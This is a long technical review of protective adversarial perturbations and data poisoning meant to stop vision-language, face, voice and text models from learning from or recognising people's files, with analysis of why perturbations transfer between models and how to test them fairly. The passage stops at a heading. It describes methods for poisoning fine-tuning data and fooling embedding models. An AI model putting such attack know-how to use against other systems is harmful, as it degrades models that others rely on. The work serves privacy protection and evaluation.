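Large vision-language models take a picture and a question and write an answer. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) built MMGuard, a protection against fine-tuning such models. It adds noise to the picture and a few words to the question, but leaves the answer correct. A further term in the objective acts on the model's attention, as DeContext does in image editors. One version steers the answer's attention towards the added words and the most heavily altered patches of the picture. Unaltered data contains neither, so a model that has learned to rely on them should do badly on such data.

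For the hardest test, Zhao and colleagues used two surrogates, Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4, and held out five models from other families: Llama 3.2, LLaVA 1.5, InternVL 3.5, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V. The table shows the accuracy of three of the five on questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and about everyday scenes (RealWorldQA).

| Model and questions | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on unprotected data | Fine-tuned on protected data |
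|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TextVQA | 14.5% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma, TextVQA | 54.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| GLM, TextVQA | 0.0% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama, RealWorldQA | 49.7% | 56.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemma, RealWorldQA | 36.6% | 56.2% | 50.3% |
| GLM, RealWorldQA | 27.5% | 67.3% | 60.8% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that accuracy falls in every case. On TextVQA, however, the operator still gets most of the benefit of the data. Llama gains 67.5 percentage points from unprotected data and 61.5 from protected data. Part of that gain may come only from learning the expected form of answer, which would also explain GLM's initial score of zero. On RealWorldQA, the protection removes about half of Llama's much smaller gain and all of InternVL's. But that collection has only 765 questions in total, so a drop of four points represents at most about 30 answers.

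Most of the transfer comes from the attention term. Without it, noise and added words had small and unreliable effects on the held-out models, and image noise alone raised Llama's accuracy on RealWorldQA by 4.8 points. Removing the noise from the full method weakened the protection more than removing the added words did. The added words accounted for most of the damage to the posts, with three experts and three language models rating the naturalness of the text at 2.0 out of 3 on average, down from 2.9. Purifying both the images and the text reduced the models' loss of accuracy to less than four points.

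Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, reached the opposite conclusion about noise and text. To keep a model from learning who is in a photograph, they had a language model rewrite the captions. In the stronger version, captions for photographs of Donald Trump mention Joe Biden instead of him. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 on the photographs and rewritten captions, along with a general collection of captioned pictures, and asked it to identify Trump in 200 other photographs.

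| Alteration | 100 altered pairs | 20 altered pairs | 5 altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96.5% | 70% |
| Noise and added words, the method of Liu and colleagues | 98% | 83% | 72% |
| Captions naming both people | 93.5% | 91% | 63% |
| Captions naming only the other person | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Captions naming only the other person, with image noise | 81.5% | 54.5% | 18% |

The effect comes from the rewritten captions, since adding image noise mostly undoes it. With other celebrities, captions that named only the second person reduced identification to 0% for 10 of 11 pairs of names.

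The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they change different texts. MMGuard adds words to the question and does not change the answer. Yi and colleagues replace the name in the caption, which is the text the model learns to produce. Their change is therefore closer to deliberate mislabelling than to a protective perturbation. They describe the captions as factually accurate, but a caption that mentions only Biden next to a picture of Trump could mislead people as well as models.

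They did not set aside a separate model to test whether the method transfers. Wrong names would probably mislead other models too, since the method doesn't depend on a surrogate's gradients, but only a test could show how many altered pairs would be needed. The experiment also seems to have included no correctly captioned photographs of the same person, although a real operator would probably find some.

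### Pretrained models and shortcuts

Many of these weaker results involve pretrained models. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining lets a model ignore the shortcut. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on protected CIFAR-10 pictures with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures for Huang and colleagues' original method, two later methods, and BAIT, which Li, Xu and colleagues propose.

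| Protection | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| REM | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% |

A pretrained network scored 84.1% on unprotected data, so TUE, which worked best of the three older methods against networks trained from scratch, gave almost no protection here. Accuracy fell step by step as the researchers replaced pretrained layers with untrained ones, which is good evidence that pretraining is why the protection fails. Using a pretrained network as the surrogate to recompute the perturbations of Huang and colleagues helped little, lowering accuracy only from 61.8% to 59.8%.

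The explanation is that a pretrained network can already tell a cat from a lorry, so the picture itself is an easy cue and the network has less need of the shortcut. BAIT makes the perturbation compete with the picture. It computes one pattern for each class, and chooses the pattern d_j for class j to minimise

L(f(x_i + d_j), j)

where x_i is a picture of a different class, i. The pattern for "lorry" must therefore make the network answer "lorry" even when the picture shows a cat. Meanwhile, the surrogate continues to train on pictures that carry the pattern of their own class. A pattern strong enough to overrule the picture can also keep a pretrained network from learning from it. BAIT survived ordinary JPEG compression, but not the most severe setting, where accuracy rose to 68%.

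Li, Xu and colleagues tested only images, so their finding remains unconfirmed for text. The results on BERT and RoBERTa seem to contradict it, because both models were pretrained and the symbols still worked. But an exclamation mark that always accompanies the same label is an unusually easy cue, and both models are small and old by current standards. BERT also showed a sign of resistance. It took about 250 training steps to stop learning from the reviews, whereas a small network without pretraining stopped almost at once when trained on the best word substitutions. Li, Liu and Gao suggest that BERT first had to overcome what it had learned in pretraining. Settling the question would require training the same text model with and without pretraining on the same altered texts, using both word substitutions and symbols, and then repeating the test on a recent language model.

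## Why some perturbations carry over and others do not

A symbol that always accompanies one label can mislead any text model that learns from the labels, but a perturbation computed on a surrogate may not work on other models. PhotoGuard protected faces equally well on two versions of Stable Diffusion and not at all on a third, SDXL. Results vary similarly across face recognisers and voice cloners. The angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's explains much of the difference.

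### The angle between two gradients

A gradient has one entry for each number in the file. Together the entries give a direction, and the most harmful small perturbation changes the file in that direction. The protector can only follow the surrogate's gradient, so the harm to the target depends on how closely the surrogate's and target's gradients align.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into a formula. Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient and g the target's. If the budget ε limits the overall size of the perturbation, the best choice against the surrogate is d = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. For small perturbations, the target's error then rises by about

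d · g = ε × ‖g‖ × cos(ĝ, g)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. When it is negative, the perturbation lowers the target's error.

Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 4. A perturbation computed on the target itself has a cosine of 1 with that gradient and raises the error by 2. If a perturbation computed on a surrogate has a cosine of 0.3, it raises the error by only 0.6. It would need 3.3 times the budget to raise the error by 2, which could easily make an invisible change visible.

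The share of photographs protected at a given cosine depends on how secure the matches were to begin with. The same perturbation can work on a photograph whose match is lost once the error rises by 0.5 and fail on one that needs a rise of 0.7. The same cosine can therefore protect nearly everyone or almost no one, so a cosine of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of photographs are protected.

The surrogate's perturbation is about 60 times as effective as random noise of the same size. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values, and in a space with that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.005, positive or negative, with any given gradient. This estimate holds only for small changes. Loud noise can do harm that the formula leaves out, which may be why random noise matched SafeSpeech on about half of the voice cloners in RVCBench.

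The formula also explains why targets with long gradients are easy to disrupt even with a poor surrogate. Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines and malicious Android apps from harmless ones. The simple versions had shorter gradients and were harder to fool. They also made better surrogates, because their error changes more smoothly and depends less on the training data. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. Fawkes likewise transferred better from a surrogate that reacts less to small changes.

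For perturbations that act during training, the same formula applies to the error the trained model later makes on unaltered files. The best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target. Demontis and colleagues tested this on digits and on photographs of six famous people, but on the faces neither simple nor complex surrogates clearly worked better, probably because each training set had only 300 pictures. Most of the models were also far simpler than a modern face recogniser, so this is weak evidence about tools like Fawkes.

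### When the cosine does not exist

The cosine between a face recogniser's gradient and a speech recogniser's is undefined, because computing it requires multiplying matching entries and the two gradients have none. The gradient for the face crop has 37,632 entries, one for each colour value, while the gradient for a second of speech has 16,000, one for each sampled instant.

An undefined cosine is worse than a cosine of zero, which the protector can try to raise by looking for a better surrogate. The cosine is undefined when the target can't take the file as input, and a better surrogate doesn't change that. Converting the file doesn't help either, because a portrait converted to audio contains no words to protect.

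When two models do different things with the same kind of file, the cosine between their gradients can take any value. The nearly perpendicular gradients of diffusion editors and GANs would explain why Mist did poorly against GANs and Anti-Forgery did poorly against diffusion editors. A perturbation halfway between two perpendicular gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it should do about 71% of the possible harm to each model. The gradients of speaker and speech recognisers seem better aligned, since V-Cloak ruined transcripts until its developers added a loss term to prevent this.

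### Where the straight line bends

The formula assumes that the target's error rises linearly, but protection tools take many steps, and the gradients change from one step to the next. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine between the surrogate and target gradients throughout the search, using many pairs of models. After the first few steps, the two gradients pointed in increasingly different directions.

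The effect is large. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred methods under the same conditions. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to alter 1,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested the altered photographs on other models. The table shows the share that each model misclassified. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, like ResNet-50, whereas ViT is a transformer.

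| Search on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps, each keeping part of the earlier direction | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| The same, corrected with gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Taking ten steps instead of one makes the perturbation nearly perfect against the surrogate but less effective against the other models, because the extra steps fit it to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that those models lack. The last two methods average out some of these peculiarities. Randomly resizing and shifting the picture during the search also does this, and Gu and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid overfitting the surrogate. LowKey's blur may help for the same reason.

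### Why separately trained models agree at all

In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated gradients would be almost perpendicular. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several explanations for why the gradients of different models are more closely aligned than that.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model. If a cosine of α with the gradient is enough to fool it, there can be up to 1/α² of them, or 11 for a cosine of 0.3. In one experiment with two simple networks trained on handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 perturbations that fooled the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. With two convolutional networks, which are closer to face recognisers, they found only 15, of which 2 also fooled the second network.

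They also measured how far a digit had to move before each model changed its answer. In the adversarial direction, the first network changed its answer at a distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the first's. A perturbation of size 5 therefore went well past both boundaries. On such a small image, though, that changes a typical pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which anybody would notice. A protective perturbation has to be less noticeable, so it cannot go nearly as far past the boundaries.

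Tramèr and colleagues showed that perturbations don't always transfer between models. They built a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, on which perturbations failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the fact that the same perturbations fool different networks to the training data. Pictures contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label, and separately trained networks learn many of the same ones. To show this, they altered pictures so that a network misread them, for example a dog as a cat, and labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. Although these labels looked wrong to people, a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, against 10% for guessing.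 The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of, for example, cats.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five designs on a similar dataset made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from this dataset, the more often perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that design. This result is only suggestive because it rests on five designs, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. But it fits what Olivier and colleagues found with speech recognisers, where attacks that made a model output a chosen sentence transferred best between models pretrained on the same speech.

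A newer explanation is that perturbations carry over when networks arrange their features in similar ways. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different features therefore overlap, and a change aimed at one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks in which they controlled how often features occurred together. When features occurred independently, each training run arranged them differently, and 5% of perturbations transferred between runs. The share rose to 33% when some features came in pairs, and to 98% when the data determined the whole arrangement.

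Those rates come from toy networks. In vision transformers trained on real pictures, Stevinson and colleagues found that the pattern of overlaps was similar across runs, but they didn't measure transfer there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability in toy models and a ResNet18, but in the ResNet18 it could show only that making the model more robust changes superposition, not that changing superposition affects robustness. The explanations are compatible, because the data supply the shared patterns and superposition may determine which small changes exploit them.

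### Changes to the file and changes inside the network

Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating all of a network's feature directions does not change the best input perturbation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) used rotation to explain why some perturbations transfer and others don't.

Consider a network that turns a file x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and multiplies these by weights w to get its output, w · φ(x). A second network stores the same information rotated. Its list is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is the rotation, and its weights are Qᵀw. Its output is

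(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The rotation cancels, so the two networks give the same output for every file, and a perturbation added to a file harms both equally.

Now suppose somebody adds a change r to the list inside the network instead. The first output changes by w · r, but the second changes by (Qᵀw) · r, which equals w · (Qr), and here the rotation doesn't cancel. The most harmful change to the first network is r = ε w / ‖w‖. The harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first is then

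R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine between w and its rotated copy.

An example with two numbers shows the difference. Suppose the first network stores (3, 1) and outputs the first number, 3. The second stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3), and outputs the second number, also 3. (Strictly, swapping is a reflection, but the argument is the same.) Subtracting 2 from the first stored number in each network lowers the first network's output to 1 but leaves the second's at 3. Altering the file so that the first network stores (1, 1) makes the second store (1, 1) too, so both outputs fall to 1.

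For a random rotation, R averages 0, and half the time the change pushes the second output the wrong way. The expected size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2 / πH). With H = 512 dimensions that is 0.035, so the change typically has about 3.5% as much effect on the second network as on the first. Gupta and colleagues derive a bound that implies the chance of R reaching 0.3 in either direction is below one in a billion.

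The researchers tested the idea on ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They took 20 pictures of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make one, three, five or seven of the networks assign them another class, then tried it on the other networks. Changes to the pictures worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly worse. Changes to the internal representation worked on the original networks but mostly failed on new ones, however many networks the search had used. The exception was changes to the first layer, which sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that point. The results for language models were broadly similar. Changes to the text could transfer, but changes to internal representations seldom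 did.

Users of protection tools only ever alter files, so this result is encouraging for them, but the proof assumes that the two networks agree on every file, including altered ones. Whether they do is what a user needs to know. Training makes face recognisers agree on ordinary photographs but not on photographs with a LowKey perturbation, and the ResNet-50 results above show how far good classifiers can differ. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

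The argument does establish that a different arrangement of embeddings does not by itself stop a perturbation from carrying over, because rotation leaves every distance between embeddings the same. Fawkes also chooses its decoy as photographs, not as a fixed list of numbers, so the decoy's embedding rotates together with the user's. If Fawkes fails on another recogniser, the two models must differ in how they respond to pictures by more than a rotation.

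### When the representations line up

Changes to a network's internal representations can transfer to another network if both represent the same input with similar vectors. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The average cosine similarity between the versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Changes to these representations consistently transferred between versions.

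They also used CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotation, and some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. Two models can therefore organise information in nearly the same way but represent it along unrelated directions, as in the rotated example.

This exception may become more common. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models grow more alike as they improve, even when they handle different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found, using CKA, that architecture type predicts similarity in the middle layers better than the company or the training data does, but another measure was inconclusive. Even a high CKA score would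 not be enough to show that a perturbation will carry over, because CKA does not distinguish aligned representations from rotated ones.

### Shared parts and several surrogates

Two systems are most likely to react alike to a perturbation when they share a component. This is why the public models in the TransferBreaker experiments were good surrogates for their fine-tuned copies.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) offers the clearest comparison. The researchers tested ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that embed images, sounds and text in one common space. Both models build on CLIP, but ImageBind uses a version with a transformer and AudioCLIP uses one with a ResNet-50. The researchers used public CLIP models of both designs as surrogates. They perturbed 100 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, to make each match a randomly chosen label.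 The table shows how often this succeeded.

| Surrogate | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a transformer | 100% | 1% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 0% | 88% |
| Both | 100% | 90% |

Perturbations transfer almost perfectly between models of the same design but not between models of different designs. The AudioCLIP figures are for a partly trained version that is still close to the original CLIP. The perturbations failed on the finished version, so enough further training can prevent transfer between two models with a common origin.

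Using both surrogates covers both targets, but each target still has a close relative in the search. For a less familiar target, the benefit of more surrogates depends on how well the gradients already agree. Suppose every pair of models, target included, has a cosine of c, and the protector follows the average of k surrogate gradients, scaled to equal length. The cosine with the target is then

c × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

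With c = 0.3, two surrogates give 0.37 and four give 0.44. No number of surrogates gives more than √0.3, or about 0.55, because averaging removes the peculiarities of the surrogates but not those of the target. If c is 0, adding surrogates doesn't help. Real models aren't so evenly spaced, but the arithmetic is consistent with results in voice cloning, where AntiFake used several encoders and still did much worse on unseen systems.

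Amazon's Titan, a commercial embedding model whose design is secret, was a harder target. Only 3% of the perturbations transferred to it directly. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues started from these perturbations and adjusted each picture according to Titan's responses, the success rate rose to 42%, compared with 30% when they started from scratch. This cost about a dollar per picture, which a user could afford for a few portraits. But the method requires a service that lets outsiders see its embeddings, and a private surveillance company has no reason to allow that.

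### One space for pictures, sound and text

Joint embedding spaces look like a way around the undefined cosine. In ImageBind, a recording of barking tends to lie near the word "dog", although the training data never paired sounds with text. The link comes from images, which the training data paired with both. To move a photograph x towards a text y, Zhang, Jha and colleagues minimise

1 − cos(E_image(x + d), E_text(y))

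The same recipe works with a recording in place of the photograph and a sound encoder in place of E_image.

In this space, a perturbed photograph can match a wrong label much more closely than an unaltered photograph matches its correct label on average. On ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its correct label was only 0.29. Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 gave a similarity of 0.57 with a wrong label, and 93% of the photographs then matched that label. Allowing changes of up to 16/255 raised the similarity to 0.96.

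Every program that relies on the embedding inherits the error, including programs that the person altering the file does not know about. In one test, an image generator produced new pictures from the embeddings of perturbed photographs. A separate classifier gave 64% of these pictures the target label and none the original label. The generator was weak, since the classifier recognised only 42% of the pictures it produced from unaltered photographs.

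One altered photograph can thus change the text or images a system generates and the sounds it retrieves. But the perturbation itself consists of changes to pixels, so it cannot be added to a voice message. Protecting a recording requires a second search, using the sound encoder, for a perturbation that works on audio.

None of these experiments tested whether a system could still recognise a particular person. If an operator stored faces and voices in one joint space, an altered portrait might no longer lead to the person's voice, but every unaltered portrait still would. JPEG compression reduced the perturbations' success on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, although including an approximation of JPEG in the search for perturbations brought it back to 88%.

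Later work has studied the problem more widely and begun to address it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) lists CrossFire, a similar method for images and sound. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) examines ImageBind and two other joint models, LanguageBind and UniBind, across six kinds of data. *RLBind* (2025) reports that LanguageBind's performance collapses under perturbation, and retrains the model to match altered inputs with the right text again. An operator can also use this kind of training against protective perturbations.

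### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases by model input and output, when the perturbation acts, and what the surrogate and target models share. Shared pretrained weights often accompany strong transfer, but they aren't necessary, since V-Cloak and AudioShield did well without any known shared components. The required output matters at least as much, because far more perturbation directions lead to some wrong transcript than to one particular sentence.

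Perturbations that act during training may also have no effect on a pretrained model, an obstacle that gradient alignment doesn't capture. The ratings in the last column are rough because the experiments used different measures and budgets, and several lacked a noise control.

| Case | Input | Output to disrupt | When it acts | What surrogate and target share | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
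| LowKey on Amazon's service | Photograph | Embedding | In the reference database | The task | Strong |
| LowKey on CLIP adapted to faces | Photograph | Embedding | In the reference database | The task, but not the pretraining | Weak |
| Mist on StarGAN | Photograph | Edited picture | At use | Only the kind of file | Weak |
| PhotoGuard on SDXL | Photograph | Pictures of the person | During fine-tuning | The general design | None |
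| E2E-VGuard on commercial cloning | Recording | Cloned voice | When the service copies the voice | Unknown | Strong |
| DeepSpeech perturbations on similar recognisers | Recording | One chosen sentence | At use | Design and training data | None |
| Public speech recognisers and fine-tuned copies | Recording | Any wrong transcript | At use | Pretrained weights | Strong |
| AudioShield on commercial recognisers | Recording | Any wrong transcript | At use | The task | Strong |
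| V-Cloak on other speaker recognisers | Recording | Voiceprint | At use | The task | Strong |
| Symbols in film reviews on BERT | Text | Label | During training | The labels | Strong |
| Noise and added words on pretrained CLIP | Photograph and caption | Match between the two | During fine-tuning | The task and, in one case, a similar design | Strong on ResNet-101, almost none on ViT-B/32 |
| CLIP perturbations on ImageBind | Photograph | Joint embedding | At use | CLIP pretraining and design | Strong |

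## What evidence would show that a countermeasure carries over

A countermeasure can carry over in several senses, and each needs its own test because strong evidence for one can leave the others unproven. Photographs altered with LowKey disrupted Amazon's recognition service, which LowKey's developers couldn't inspect. That result doesn't show what the same photographs would do to an image generator, or whether LowKey's method would work on voices.

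| Claim | Test | Result that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The same file disrupts another model | Leave the file unchanged and run it through models from families that played no part in making it | Success on a close relative of the surrogate |
| The same method works on another kind of system | Run the same procedure with surrogates of the new kind, list every change, and test on held-out models of that kind | Success on the new surrogate alone |
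| The protection lasts | Keep the file unchanged while opponents process it, train on protected data and switch to newer models | Success with untouched files on today's models |

The claim that a method carries over is the hardest to test fairly, because developers almost always change something when they rebuild a protection for new data. If they may change anything, the claim means only that some perturbation works on the new system. A fair test fixes the procedure in advance, for example to move the embedding as far as possible within a limit on the perturbation's size. It allows only the changes that the new data require, which for audio might be a new encoder and a limit based on what people can hear. Developers can then add improvements one at a time and report results with and without each.

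*Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) describes a test on radio signals, which are very different from photographs. Small hardware differences leave a pattern in each transmitter's signal that software can use to identify the device. The researchers perturbed the pilot elements, which are known values that help the receiver interpret the rest of the signal. Optimised changes to a fifth of the pilot elements protected the device better than random noise on all of them with the same perturbation budget.

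If a rebuilt protection fails, researchers can compute it again with full access to the target. If it fails again, the objective doesn't suit the system, as with PhotoGuard on FLUX.1 Kontext. If full access helps, the method carries over, but the protector needs a better surrogate.

### Held-out families and strong surrogates

A study should test the countermeasure on whole families of models that were not used to develop it, and state whether each test model shares a design, training data or pretrained weights with the models that were. Otherwise, readers may mistake success on a similar model for success on unfamiliar systems.

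One failed test doesn't show that a protection can't transfer. Fawkes went from 0% to 100% protection on Face++ when its developers used a more robust surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates the size of this effect for image classifiers. Letting an attacker choose a surrogate hardened against perturbations, as well as an ordinary one, made the expected loss of accuracy 3.7 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 times as large on ImageNet.

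Whether a perturbation carries over also depends on the search method used to make it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the usual search with momentum on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on 14.5% of pictures. A method that first fine-tunes the ResNet-50 fooled it on 75.3%, with the same budget. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly warns people who defend models that surviving one set of transferred perturbations doesn't rule out that a model may still be vulnerable to others.

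### Equal conditions

Larger perturbations usually protect better, so a comparison between tools with different perturbation budgets may mostly reflect that difference. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) avoids this problem for image generators by standardising the budgets, the fine-tuning and the prompts. But budgets with the same average limit can still allow different maximum changes to a pixel. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared a perturbation spread evenly over the photograph with one concentrated on the face. Both had an average limit of 16/255 per pixel, but the concentrated one could change some pixels by up to 32/255.

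A limit of 8/255 on how much a countermeasure can change its input applies to brightness in a photograph and to air pressure in a recording, so the two limits are not equivalent, and people may notice one change far more easily than the other. Researchers who compare faces with voices should first adjust the limits until people detect the altered photographs and recordings equally often.

Tests on image generators also need matched random numbers, because two edits of the same photograph can differ even without protection. *SPIN* (2026) gives the unaltered and protected versions the same instruction, random seed and settings. It also tests with seeds that weren't used to compute the perturbation, to check whether the protection depends on a particular seed.

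A test should give the model the file in the form it would have in practice. Wang and colleagues recommend saving altered pictures as ordinary image files before testing, because the search produces fractional brightness values that such files can't store. Tests on faces should also include alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that leaving it out can misrank tools as well as inflate their scores. TIP-IM, a 2021 tool that computes its perturbation on the aligned face, protected 17.8% of photographs when the recognisers received the whole picture and 42.9% when they received the aligned face. It ranked last of four methods by 42 percentage points in the whole-picture test, but scored within the range of the other three in the aligned test.

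### A worked example of the noise control

Suppose researchers compute a perturbation on one face recogniser and test it on another. They also add random noise of the same size to the same photographs. The table shows how often each recogniser identifies the person.

| Photographs | Surrogate | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 94% |
| With random noise | 90% | 70% |
| Protected | 10% | 60% |

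The perturbation lowers recognition by 85 percentage points on the surrogate and 34 on the target, but noise alone accounts for 5 of the 85 points and 24 of the 34. The optimised effect is therefore 80 points on the surrogate and 10 on the target, so 10/80, or 12.5%, of it transfers. Without the noise control, the researchers might report that 34/85, or 40%, of the effect transfers.

A user may not mind why the recognition rate falls from 94% to 60%, but any program that adds noise would provide most of this protection. The result also gives little reason to expect protection against a third recogniser that tolerates noise as well as the surrogate does.

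The remaining 10 points could be due to chance. With 100 photographs in each condition, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so the true difference could be zero. With 1,000 per condition, the margin is about 4 points. Using the same photographs in every condition usually narrows it further.

Systems fail on some photographs even without any alteration, so counting those failures would overstate the protection's effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of attacks on hardened models, therefore includes only inputs that every system in the comparison handled correctly before alteration. Its main test also limits alterations to a small budget of 4/255, so that visible damage to the picture is less likely to explain a successful attack.

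Recognition rates can also hide an effect when they are close to 0% or 100%. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how much protection a standard perturbation lost when they aligned the faces. It lost 2.7 points with a budget of 8/255, 22.2 points with 16/255 and 5.2 points with 32/255, but the change in cosine similarity stayed between 0.028 and 0.037. The smallest budget protected almost nobody in either test and the largest protected almost everybody, so the rates had little room to differ. Studies should therefore report average similarity scores alongside the share of people recognised.

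The noise should match the perturbation's texture as well as its size, because resizing a picture weakens fine-grained changes more than smooth ones. In another experiment by Parlayıcı and colleagues, shifting the sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken image reduced the protection from a fine-grained perturbation by 30 points, but reduced that from a smoother version with the same budget by only 1.2. If the noise is finer than the perturbation, resizing may remove the noise first and make the optimisation look more useful than it is.

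Experiments that compare designed perturbations with random noise have produced very different results. *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) reports that random noise hardly affected classifiers of brain recordings, so the damage from designed perturbations of the same size must come from their design. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that both protection and random noise could make an image edit follow the typed instruction more closely.

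For voices, random noise matched SafeSpeech on about half of the systems in RVCBench. *SceneGuard* (2025) mixes speech with background sounds that suit the scene. Optimising the mix roughly doubled the reduction in speaker similarity, from 2.8% to 5.5%, under the same limits on loudness. The protection was still weak. In a test of zero-shot cloning, it lowered the average similarity of the clones only from 0.618 to 0.588.

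### From a few systems to all of them

Suppose a share r of all systems resists a protection, and researchers choose n systems at random. The chance that none of the chosen systems resists is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the share that could still resist after n successes:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a protection disrupts all three systems it is tested on, up to 63% of all systems could still resist it. If it is tested on 18 systems and disrupts them all, this upper bound falls to 15%. A single failure among the 18 raises the bound to 24%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 successes without a failure.

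*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) reports typical evidence for a current tool against facial recognition. The tool's protection averaged 95.9% for ten people against eight recognisers that its developers had not used to compute it. Even if all eight count as successes, up to 31% of recognisers in general could still resist the tool.

These bounds assume random sampling, which researchers can't achieve. They can test models that anyone can download and services that accept them as customers, but they can't access many private surveillance systems. Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would, because five networks with the same pretraining may all fail for the same reason. The bounds therefore understate the real uncertainty.

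The number of people matters as well as the number of files, because fifty photographs of one person provide little information about anyone else. In RVCBench, Jin and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole speakers, each with all of that speaker's recordings, when they estimated the uncertainty in their results.

### Ordinary processing

A file may go through several changes before it reaches an unwanted model, and a protection that survives each one separately may not survive them together. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) protected 100 portraits, compressed them as JPEG files and then halved their width and height. They scored how similar the resulting edits were to edits of the unprotected originals, with 1 meaning identical and higher scores meaning weaker protection.

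| Protection | Editor | Before processing | After processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | GAN | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Anti-Forgery | GAN | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| FaceLock | Diffusion | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| FaceShield | Diffusion | 0.87 | 0.88 |

DF-RAP lost most of its effect even though its developers designed it to survive the compression used by social networks. Sun and colleagues conclude that protections of this kind hold up poorly under sequences of compression and resizing. By this measure, however, FaceLock kept most of its effect, and FaceShield had little effect to begin with. The experiment also needed unprotected portraits, compressed and resized in the same way, for comparison. Without them, some of the remaining difference may come from the smaller picture instead of the protection.

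### Opponents who know the tool

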